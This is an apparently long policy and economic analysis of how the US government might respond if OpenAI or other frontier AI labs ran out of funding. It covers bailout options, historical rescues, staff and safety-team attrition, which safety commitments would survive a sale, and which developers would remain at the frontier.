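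**Full public ownership** needs the clearest permission from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without Congress's approval, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes. Even if the owners wanted to sell, a federal agency can't acquire a company to act on its behalf unless a law specifically allows it.

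The Federal Reserve can create money for emergency loans, but since 2010 it has had to lend through programmes open to many companies, and it can't lend to insolvent ones. It couldn't set up a programme just to rescue OpenAI. In a general credit crisis, a broad programme might help OpenAI's suppliers and possible buyers, or a lab that was short of cash but still solvent.

### Should it?

The national-security argument is that if American leadership over China in AI is vital and private investors won't pay for it, the government should. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" for people who think winning the race with China is existential. Data centres take years to build and their returns are uncertain, so investors who can't wait might abandon a useful project.

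The security argument is for having leading AI companies, and OpenAI is only one of them. Sacks says the others would take its place. He is probably right if only one lab closed, since its rivals would have the money to hire its researchers and serve its customers. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry, because so many other companies depend on its deals. In that case, several of Sacks's five companies would be in trouble at once. Google and Meta could still pay for their own models, though, so even then the country would have some frontier developers. The security argument for a rescue would be strongest if the failing lab had something the others couldn't quickly replace, such as a clearly better model in military use.

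Supporters of a rescue could also argue that a lab's failure would damage the financial system. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) opposes a bailout but agrees that AI is overleveraged and could do devastating harm in a cash crisis. Albergotti sees no parallel with banks, and he has a point about the lab itself. A failed bank can lock up its customers' savings and start runs on other banks, while a failed lab's customers mainly lose a service. The lab's suppliers have borrowed heavily, so their lenders could still lose money. But if the government wanted to protect those lenders, supporting them directly would probably cost less than paying for a lab's research.

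Leicht thinks that much of the money in an AI bubble could be put to other uses. Many of the planned data centres don't exist yet, and other companies could use the chips and hire the staff, whereas car factories are harder to convert. He expects large investors to bear most of the losses. That is harder to believe now, after another year of borrowing and building, than when he wrote it a few weeks after Friar's remark.

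Leicht thinks OpenAI benefited from seeming too big to fail, whether or not it wanted a bailout, because politicians would hesitate to withdraw support from the industry and investors would feel safer. This worked only while nobody said so openly. After Friar did, the White House publicly ruled out a bailout, and critics began to treat even unrelated OpenAI proposals, such as support for chip-making, as requests for one. Leicht worries that a lab asking for special treatment could turn people against government help for AI in general.

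Leicht gives two political reasons why a rescue is unlikely. Governments save companies that have many workers in important states or are vital to defence, and OpenAI has few workers, mostly in California. A crash would also make OpenAI's claim to be vital less convincing, since voters would ask why something so important had missed its revenue targets. Even Lockheed, a major weapons maker, got its $250 million loan guarantee in 1971 by a single vote in the Senate. Trump's interest in government stakes in companies has since weakened Leicht's argument a little, because this administration seems more willing to own companies than Leicht expected. But voters may be much less willing to pay for a failing company than to own part of a successful one.

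Opponents of a bailout want politicians to commit against one before a crisis. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer sees growing signs of a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescue. As a political warning, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis write that the Obama administration never recovered from the impression that it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope alone.

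A believable refusal could also make a crisis less likely. Investors who expect a rescue will lend to a risky company too cheaply, so it borrows more and does more damage if it fails. But a government that has said no in advance can change its mind when the damage becomes visible, and investors know this. A refusal "under any circumstance" would also rule out small, useful payments, such as a few million dollars to keep a bankrupt lab's security team guarding its model weights.

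*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 proposal by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that the government should take over a failed lab and split it in two. A public laboratory supervised by Congress would develop the models, and regulated utilities, like those that supply water or electricity, would run the computing. The government would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, and it would not compensate executives or investors for their losses. Staff would earn civil-service salaries, and those who wanted more could leave.

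The hardest part would be keeping the researchers. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, while OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a report Warren cites. If only one lab closed, many of the best-paid researchers would probably leave for a rival. The plan could work better if labs closed across the sector, because researchers would have fewer offers.

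A public lab would also be expensive. OpenAI's research costs an estimated $53 billion a year, more than a quarter of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders cite for all federal research and development. A public lab could spend far less, but its models might then fall behind. Schneier and Sanders also say that the leading models are similar and that free ones are only months behind. If so, the public would lose less from a lab's failure than they suggest, and a cheaper option would be to run free models on public computers, as they say some countries already do.

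### Iridium, OneWeb and General Motors

**Iridium** ran a satellite phone network. Motorola and other investors had spent about $5 billion on it, but few people wanted the bulky, expensive phones. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Motorola was preparing to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere when private investors bought the system for $25 million in late 2000. The Defense Department gave the new company a $72 million contract for two years of unlimited calls by 20,000 government users, with options that could raise the total to $252 million by 2007. Iridium survived, listed on the stock market in 2009 and later replaced its satellites, but the original investors lost nearly everything.

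The government could save Iridium with so little money because the satellites, the expensive part, were already in orbit and worked for many more years. A lab could similarly stop research and sell access to its existing models, but those would be out of date within a year. Iridium's military users also had no good substitute, whereas the Pentagon can buy AI from several companies.

**OneWeb**, a London company building a network of internet satellites, is much more like a loss-making lab. It had raised more than $3 billion and launched 74 of a planned 648 satellites when SoftBank, its largest investor and now one of OpenAI's, stopped funding it. OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. The British government and the Indian group Bharti each put in $500 million to buy it that year. The top civil servant at the business ministry had warned that Britain could lose the whole sum and asked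 for a formal instruction before going ahead.

Britain also received a special share that gave it a say over the company's ownership and security. New investors followed, including SoftBank, and OneWeb finished its network in 2023 and merged with the French operator Eutelsat. The investment was a success for the company, but by the end of 2024, after a fall in Eutelsat's shares, Britain's stake was worth less than half of what the government had paid. In 2025 Britain agreed to invest another €163 million.

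OneWeb knew roughly how many satellites it had left to launch, so its rescuers could estimate the cost of finishing. A lab has no such end point, because every new model leads to a more expensive one. OneWeb also had rights to radio frequencies, which kept their value during the bankruptcy.

Of the three, only **General Motors** received a rescue large enough to matter to OpenAI. In December 2008, after a rescue bill failed in the Senate, President Bush lent GM $13.4 billion from a fund that Congress had created for financial companies. Under President Obama the total rose to $49.5 billion. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and sold its best assets to a new company less than six weeks later. The US government received about 61% of the new company, a health-care trust for retired workers 17.5%, Canada's federal and Ontario governments about 12%, the old bondholders 10%, and the old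 shareholders nothing. GM recovered, and the Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the rescue.

A government can finance a bankruptcy that private lenders can't, as the United States and Canada did for GM. They lent it $33 billion, about four times what private lenders provided for LyondellBasell's bankruptcy that year. But GM employed around 90,000 people in the United States, its suppliers and dealers employed many more, and its factories could make money once its debts were gone. The U.S. fund that paid for the rescue has since closed to new investments, so a president who wanted to save a lab on this scale would need Congress to approve the money, which Bush's allies failed to achieve for the carmakers.

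| | Public money from the main rescuing government | How long it would cover OpenAI's 2026 burn |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium | $72 million for the first two years | 14 hours |
| OneWeb | $500 million | 4 days |
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | 13 months |

The sums are not adjusted for inflation. In all three cases, bankruptcy cleared away old debts and left the earlier owners with little or nothing, so a government could save a lab without saving its investors. That would make a rescue easier to defend politically, but the lab would have to survive weeks or months in court before it got most of the help.

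### What could a rescuer demand?

A government that pays for a rescue can write conditions into the contract without first passing a law to regulate AI. Its bargaining power is greatest while the lab has no other offer, and it can keep some of that power by paying in stages. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected GM's first recovery plan, forced out its chief executive and gave the company 60 days to produce a better one. To receive the next payment, a lab might have to fund its security team, let outside experts test each new model and get approval for large training runs.

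Iridium's rescue included an unusual safety condition that let the government order the company to bring down its satellites in certain circumstances, in return for covering some of the risk of their falling. A government rescuing a lab could similarly require the right to shut down a model or have its weights deleted. That would be less reliable than bringing down a satellite, because Microsoft or someone else might have a copy of the weights.

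A government that rescued a lab could reserve computing power for universities or require the lab to keep serving hospitals and public agencies. The two main arguments for a rescue lead to opposite conditions on access to the lab's models. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent, while a government that stepped in to stay ahead of China would want to keep the weights secret.

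A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In the Intel deal, the US government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can also have a lot of control with almost no ownership. In 2025 it approved the Japanese purchase of US Steel in return for a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in a lab could block a foreign sale or the release of a dangerous model. Senator Sanders wants the government to hold half the shares so that it can block decisions that would harm Americans and push for ones that would help them. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) says that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits.

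The same powers worry people who distrust the government. Sacks warned that state-owned AI would "curate reality". He thought officials could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans and reward approved behaviour, and he feared the country might beat China only to copy its system of social control. The government could do some of this without owning a lab, as the export-control order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. But a company can publicise or challenge an order, whereas an owner could quietly influence a model's answers by choosing the company's managers. An independent board and published rules for the model's behaviour would reduce the danger, if later governments respected them.

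Other critics argue that federal involvement would stifle the companies' innovation and growth, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warned that a government with a large stake would have reason never to let the companies fail. It would also have reason to regulate them gently. If it owned half of a lab worth $200 billion and a safety pause cut the lab's value by a fifth, the public fund would lose $20 billion, and the officials who ordered the pause would have to explain the loss.

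## What would happen to the staff and the safety teams?

Many of a lab's best researchers would probably leave before its money ran out, because their pay would fall with the share price and rivals could hire them straight away. Safety teams would shrink too, though firing them would save very little. Most of the lab's safety promises would not bind a company that bought its assets.

### Why staff would leave early

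OpenAI pays its staff largely in shares, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The 110 staff at its British arm cost £258 million that year, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $500,000 and receives $6 million of shares over four years, for total pay of $2 million a year. If the share price halves, total pay falls to $1.25 million a year, and a rival that offers $2 million is offering a 60% raise.

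The lab could grant more shares to make up the difference, which would dilute its investors' stakes. OpenAI's share-based pay ran at $10.4 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, which is 0.8% of the company at its November valuation. If the valuation fell by 90%, the same pay would require giving staff 8% of the company every year. OpenAI could pay them in cash instead, but in the weak-sales case it would then run out of money in July 2028 rather than October.

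Staff at a private company also need someone to buy their shares. In August 2026, OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $7 billion in shares, bringing the total from three such sales since 2024 to more than $15 billion, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*. These sales would probably stop when other funding did, leaving staff with shares they couldn't sell.

The effect would vary from person to person. Someone who received shares when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion would still have a large gain at half the current price, while a recent hire would have a loss. Some employees are also rich enough to leave whenever they like. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion of shares by June. When Anthropic went public, *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) asked whether its new millionaires would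 go, so a high share price can also lead staff to leave.

California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can leave for a rival immediately. Bankruptcy would make it harder to keep people. Under section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company can pay an executive a retention bonus only if the executive has a genuine offer from another business and is essential to the company's survival. A judge could approve bonuses for ordinary researchers more easily. Employees' unpaid wages rank ahead of most unsecured debts, but only up to $17,150 per person, and any shares they hold rank last.

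### What happens at other distressed companies

*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared each of 2,448 Swedish companies that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011 with a similar company that did not. It measured workers' ability using their scores from military service tests, which nearly all young men in Sweden used to take and which covered both reasoning and traits such as persistence. It defined each company's most talented workers as the top 5% of its scorers.

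As bankruptcy approached, the most talented workers were 65% more likely to leave than the average worker. If a fifth of average employees left in a year, for example, a third of the most talented would. Distressed companies did not hire enough talented people to replace them.

The departures seem to have been voluntary. Companies did not fire their most talented workers at a higher rate than before. Swedish law requires all but the smallest companies to lay off their newest employees first, and talented workers often left before they would have been laid off under that rule.

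Baghai and colleagues also looked at exporters whose foreign customers' currencies had lost value. All these companies were likely to suffer, but talented workers left mainly the ones with a lot of debt. This suggests people were responding to the risk of bankruptcy as well as to weak sales. OpenAI's compute contracts could worry its staff in the same way.

The median company in the study had only 18 employees, and the analysis covered only men. The results held without the smallest companies, but none of the companies was much like a frontier lab. AI researchers probably have more job offers than the Swedish workers did. They also have more unvested shares to lose by leaving, which would keep some of them at the lab until the share price fell.

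A lab would struggle to replace the people it lost. NBER's *Job Applications to Distressed Firms* (2012) summarises research by Jennifer Brown and David Matsa, who used data from a large job-search website, mostly on big financial companies during the 2008 recession. Distressed companies received fewer and weaker applications for the same jobs, even though advertised salaries did not fall. Applications dropped most among people who would have had to move from another state, and jobs that required a lot of education were particularly hard to fill. Both findings are bad news for a lab that recruits researchers from all over the world.

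### The threat to leave in November 2023

In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them and match their pay.

Only a handful of people had resigned when the board took Altman back, so nobody knows how many would have left. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Still, the letter shows that nearly a whole lab can agree on a new employer in a weekend if that employer has money, computing power and rights to the lab's technology.

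Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would cost Microsoft much more now than in 2023. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, and matching their share-based pay would cost Microsoft around $10 billion a year. Microsoft could afford that if OpenAI were the only lab in trouble. If investors had abandoned the whole sector, it would probably hire only a few hundred of them.

A funding crisis would also give staff less reason to act together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff wanted the board to reinstate Sam Altman, which it could do immediately. A board can't grant new funding, and Altman might be asking everyone to stay. People would probably leave a few at a time, starting with those who had the best offers.

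### Departures in 2026

DoNews' *硅谷AI大逃杀* (2026) counts 12 executives and other senior people who left OpenAI between March and August 2026. In one week in August, Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced they were leaving. Dresser had joined only eight months earlier, and the news surprised some of OpenAI's investors, according to 乐天's *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟* (2026).

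None of the executives who left OpenAI is known to have done so because of its finances. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, and Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, both cited serious illness. DoNews attributes much of the turnover to OpenAI's shift from consumers to business customers, which changed what it needed from its managers.

OpenAI could also still recruit while it was struggling to fill its funding round. 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reports that Cat Wu, product head of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, joined OpenAI in early November, and that Wu was one of three important people to leave Claude Code within two weeks that autumn.

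### Would a lab cut its safety teams first?

Technology companies have often cut or broken up teams that work on safety, ethics or user protection, but have seldom said they did it to save money.

| Date | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Laid off about half its staff, including most of its AI ethics team | Losses of more than $4 million a day |
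| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off its ethics and society team | Part of 10,000 job cuts across the company |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team | Moving staff closer to its products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people | Spreading the work across its research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Disbanded its AGI readiness team | Moving the work to other teams |
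| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbanded its mission alignment team | Routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Put its safety teams under a research executive | Merging safety with research |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Fired three safety researchers | Breaches of its policy on sensitive information |

Twitter is the closest match for a lab in financial trouble, because Elon Musk had just bought it with $13 billion of debt when he cut its staff. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55, by May 2023. Musk cut the company's whole workforce by about the same proportion. Total trust and safety staff, including outside moderators, fell by only 30%. There is therefore little sign that Twitter cut trust and safety more deeply than the rest of the company.

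Microsoft laid off its ethics team when only about seven people were left on it, but kept a separate office for responsible AI. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive had earlier told the team there was great pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The layoffs may therefore have had more to do with speed than with savings.

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams while it could still raise plenty of money. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety teams into research under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. A merger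 can give safety researchers more influence over how a lab builds its models, but it can also leave them with a boss whose main job is to finish those models.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October arose from a dispute about conduct. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside group it had brought in to investigate a security incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, believed the company had put its near-term interests before safety. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged others from speaking openly. A lab in a funding crisis would have even more reason to worry about what its staff told outsiders.

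The strongest reason to expect safety teams to survive is that they are cheap. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff who each cost $2 million a year in cash, firing them all would save $400 million a year, about three days of its 2026 cash burn. It would save less cash if part of their pay were in stock.

Safety teams' computing power costs more than their staff, and a lab could cut it without announcing anything. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got close to that amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. If safety research used 5% of OpenAI's research budget, it would cost around $2.7 billion a year, nearly seven times as much as the staff in the example. A lab under financial pressure could keep the whole team employed but give it too little computing power to test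 its ideas on large models.

Some safety work also helps a lab make money. Business customers don't want a model that leaks their data or that strangers can easily trick, so the lab would keep its filters and misuse monitoring as long as it had customers. Research into controlling future models is more likely to be cut, because it might not pay off for years and the lab might have stopped training new models. A buyer in a licence-and-hire deal could choose which researchers to take, and might already have its own safety team.

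### Which safety commitments would survive a sale?

If someone buys a lab's shares, the lab remains the same legal entity and keeps its duties. A company that buys only the assets generally takes on only the duties it agrees to and any that the law applies to its own activities. The table covers the main commitments. Courts have not yet decided most of these points for an AI developer.

| Commitment | After a sale of the whole company | Buyer of the assets | Bankruptcy trustee |
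|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own safety framework | Continues until the new owners change it | Not bound | Bound only as far as the law enforces it |
| Public-benefit purpose | Continues until shareholders remove it | Not bound | Probably not bound, since a trustee works for creditors |
| OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general | Continue unless the parties renegotiate | Not bound, unless it agrees to them | Uncertain |
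| California's SB 53 | Continues to apply | Bound if it counts as a frontier developer | Probably bound while running the business |
| EU AI Act | Continues to apply to models sold in the EU | Probably bound if it sells the model there under its own name | Probably bound while selling there, but hard to punish |

**Safety frameworks** set out what a lab will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Labs wrote the first ones voluntarily, but SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, now requires large companies to have them. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so new owners could weaken many of the lab's promises without breaking the law.

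**Public-benefit purposes** are hard for outsiders to enforce. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the purpose, and they normally need at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million of shares is enough, which makes a lawsuit much more realistic. But shareholders with a majority of the voting power can remove the purpose, and a buyer would usually hold that majority.

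**OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general** include keeping a safety committee that can block model releases. These promises depend on the Foundation's position, so they would make little sense for a buyer that acquired the models without the Foundation. The attorneys general could ask a bankruptcy judge to make the buyer accept similar terms, but creditors might object if this lowered the sale price. A trustee might also try to reject the agreement as an unwanted contract, and the states would probably reply that they were enforcing charity law.

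SB 53 might not apply to every buyer of a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a model with a very large amount of computing power. The law would cover Google as a buyer because of its own models, but it might not cover an investment fund that bought OpenAI's weights and only sold access to them. If the fund trained the model further, the original training might count towards the threshold, but the law doesn't clearly address a buyer in this position.

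**The EU AI Act** requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to providers outside Europe, but a fine would have little effect on a bankrupt American lab because the Commission would have to compete with other creditors for the money. A buyer could also avoid the Act by withdrawing the model from Europe.

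### Would a crash help or harm AI safety?

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would welcome a crash. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay from spring 2025, argues that labs short of money would be too weak and distracted to resist new restrictions. Journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the wasted money. The essay describes this as a better opportunity than waiting for an AI accident to frighten people into acting, because nobody knows when an accident will happen and the models might already be too dangerous by then.

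*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written later that year, is more pessimistic. It predicts that people would dismiss warnings about powerful AI as marketing for failed companies. Funders would move on, journals and journalists would lose interest, and fewer talented young people would enter the field. The earlier essay predicts much the same reaction, but presents it as a reason to build alliances with other groups that want to restrict AI, such as artists and privacy campaigners.

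The later essay also lists an advantage of a crash, which is that people would have more time to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This depends on why the money stopped. If investors left because progress had stalled, the danger would be further away and the warnings would look exaggerated. But the essay acknowledges that AI could transform the economy even if the companies selling it didn't make enough money. In that case a crash would be little evidence of how dangerous AI was. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 look more like the second case, because competition from rivals' models is a large part of the problem.

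Labs with less money would train fewer large models, but training might become cheaper for those that survived. A reader of the earlier essay pointed out that a slump would mainly hurt cloud companies and leave a surplus of computing power. The author accepted this and worried that researchers would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

A reader of the later essay expected the largest training runs by 2031 to use 200 to 400 times the computing power used to train the best models of late 2025, and thought a crash might reduce that to a third. With steady growth, that would delay progress by a little over a year, or longer if growth slowed towards the end, as the reader expected. The extra time could be valuable to safety researchers if they kept their jobs.

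Crashes lead to new laws, but those laws usually address whatever hurt investors and the economy. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and on banks after the 2008 crisis. An AI crash might similarly produce rules on data-centre debt or misleading revenue figures, which would not make models safer. Politicians might also loosen safety rules to help the industry recover. Stricter regulation may also come without a crash, since investors already feared it in late 2026, according to Landymore.

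Lost funding could also hurt safety research outside the labs, because some of that research is funded by shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Its stake in OpenAI is worth about $275 billion at the November valuation, but a 90% fall would cut that to about $28 billion. Anthropic employees have also pledged shares to charity, and a falling price would reduce what safety groups could receive from them.

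**Rushed products** are a more immediate danger. A lab that needed revenue within months would be tempted to shorten its tests or release a model that its own staff considered too risky. OpenAI had plenty of cash when it paused work on its strongest model in September 2026 to do safety research. A lab with six months of cash left would find such a pause much harder. SB 53 would still require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model, but the law sets no level of risk above which the lab must hold the model back.

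## Which developers would remain at the frontier?

Google would almost certainly keep training frontier models after any of the three kinds of closure, because it has large profits from other businesses and owns more AI chips than anyone else. Anthropic would probably remain too, though a sector-wide closure could force it to shrink. Chinese developers have their own sources of money but too few chips to take the lead quickly.

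### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest-scoring public models on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on November 17 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

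| Developer | Leading model | Index score | Computing power used, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 1.58 million | Google |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 or less in October | 1.00 million | Meta |
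| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less in October | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The computing figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. They are a year old and uncertain, especially for Google, whose AI lab could have had the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so Anthropic has probably narrowed the gap with OpenAI.

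Models rank differently on different tests. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Gemini 4 models held the top three places on November 22 and Muse Wonder came fourth (杨, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Meta and SpaceX look closer to the leaders on some work, such as long office tasks, where both had models that beat Google's best in October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

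Leads are also short. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted only a little over three months. In early June 2026, two labs had a model above 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. By mid-July six did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The December ranking is therefore a poor guide to who would be ahead if OpenAI ran out of cash in 2028 or 2029, and access to money and chips is a better one.

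The large technology companies are well ahead in ownership of computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while xAI owned most of its own before SpaceX bought it. Epoch AI also reports that Google is the largest owner in the world, thanks to chips it designs itself, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

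### What each kind of closure would leave

The table is inference throughout. It assumes that OpenAI is the lab that investors refuse in a single-lab closure.

| | Single-lab closure | Sector-wide closure | General credit crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps training | Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX | Google and Meta, more slowly | Google, much more slowly |
| Shrinks | OpenAI | Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division | Nearly everyone, including Meta |
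| Absorbed or broken up | Possibly OpenAI | OpenAI and smaller labs | Labs that run out of cash, if anyone can afford them |
| Chips and data centres | Rivals rent most of them within months | Ordinary cloud and advertising work; some sit idle | Lenders take over some; building sites stop |
| Customers | Mostly Anthropic and Google | Google, Microsoft and free models | Many spend less or choose cheaper models |
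| Researchers | Rival labs | Profitable technology companies; some leave the field | Universities, or a public laboratory if a government creates one |

If OpenAI failed alone, its chips would mostly stay where they are, and Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would look for new customers to use them. The other four developers used about 4.4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Taking over all of OpenAI's would give them 40% more. OpenAI's own computing power quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace a lab would grow by the same percentage in about three months.

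Other buyers would also compete with rival labs for the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI, and many of them could use more. Smaller developers might also want some. Reflection AI, an American start-up, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for chips through 2029. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Reflection's two main contracts give it roughly 0.1 gigawatts of computing power, about a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A glut could let a company like this rent far more computing power for the same money, if it still had investors.

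**Anthropic** is the hardest case to place. It has more cash than any other independent lab, but much of it came from a stock market that a sector-wide closure would shut. Suppose that happened and its revenue fell by half:

- Revenue: half of $68 billion = $34 billion a year.
- Compute bills: $70 billion a year, the amount due in the next twelve months.
- Other cash costs: about $23 billion a year, judging by the third quarter.
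- Burn: $70 billion + $23 billion − $34 billion = $59 billion a year.
- Runway: $200 billion ÷ $59 billion = 3.4 years.

Anthropic could make its money last longer by cutting spending, but its compute bills may rise after the first year, which would use the money up sooner. A listed company can usually sell shares at some price, even in a bad market. If Anthropic's value fell 80% from its first-day close, to $350 billion, selling new shares worth a tenth of that would raise $35 billion and pay for another seven months. Anthropic would more likely shrink than disappear, but it might stop competing to train the largest models while it waited for investors to return.

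**SpaceX** would be affected by a sector-wide loss of private funding partly because other AI companies rent its chips. If Anthropic ended its $15 billion-a-year contract, SpaceX would lose that income but could use the chips for Grok. Whether it did so would depend on how much of its rocket and satellite profits Elon Musk wanted to spend on AI.

**Microsoft** could move closer to the frontier. Its licence allows it to train OpenAI's existing models further, and if OpenAI failed, it could hire many of the people who made them.

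A reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argued in the comments that companies such as Google would survive a crash and be able to choose among the failed labs' researchers and nearly finished data-centre sites. The reader estimated that by 2030 a developer would need 2 to 4 gigawatts for training and the same amount to serve users, and that yearly revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion should cover the cost. In late 2025, when the reader wrote this, OpenAI was expecting about $20 billion. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic each had sales running at a yearly rate within the reader's range. Customers could therefore probably pay for at least one frontier developer without investors, as long as prices held up.

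### Chinese developers

If private funding dried up in the United States, Chinese developers would not directly lose theirs. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their models from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Some start-ups have sold shares in Hong Kong, although that market could easily fall along with New York's. Chinese developers also have less AI income to fall back on, with the country's six leading AI companies earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

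Chips are a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. A crash would not necessarily help them catch up, because US export controls would restrict sales of the best surplus chips to China.

Smith worried that Chinese companies could take the lead if OpenAI's failure put off American investors. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For Chinese developers to catch up, American developers would have to stop improving for about that long while Chinese developers kept improving at the same speed. This is very unlikely if only OpenAI failed, since Google and Anthropic would continue. It is more plausible if funding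 dried up across the sector for a long time, but even then Google would have far more chips than any Chinese developer.

### What free models would change

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the first months of 2026, the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. The gap varies a lot by task. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 26 points behind the leader that month.

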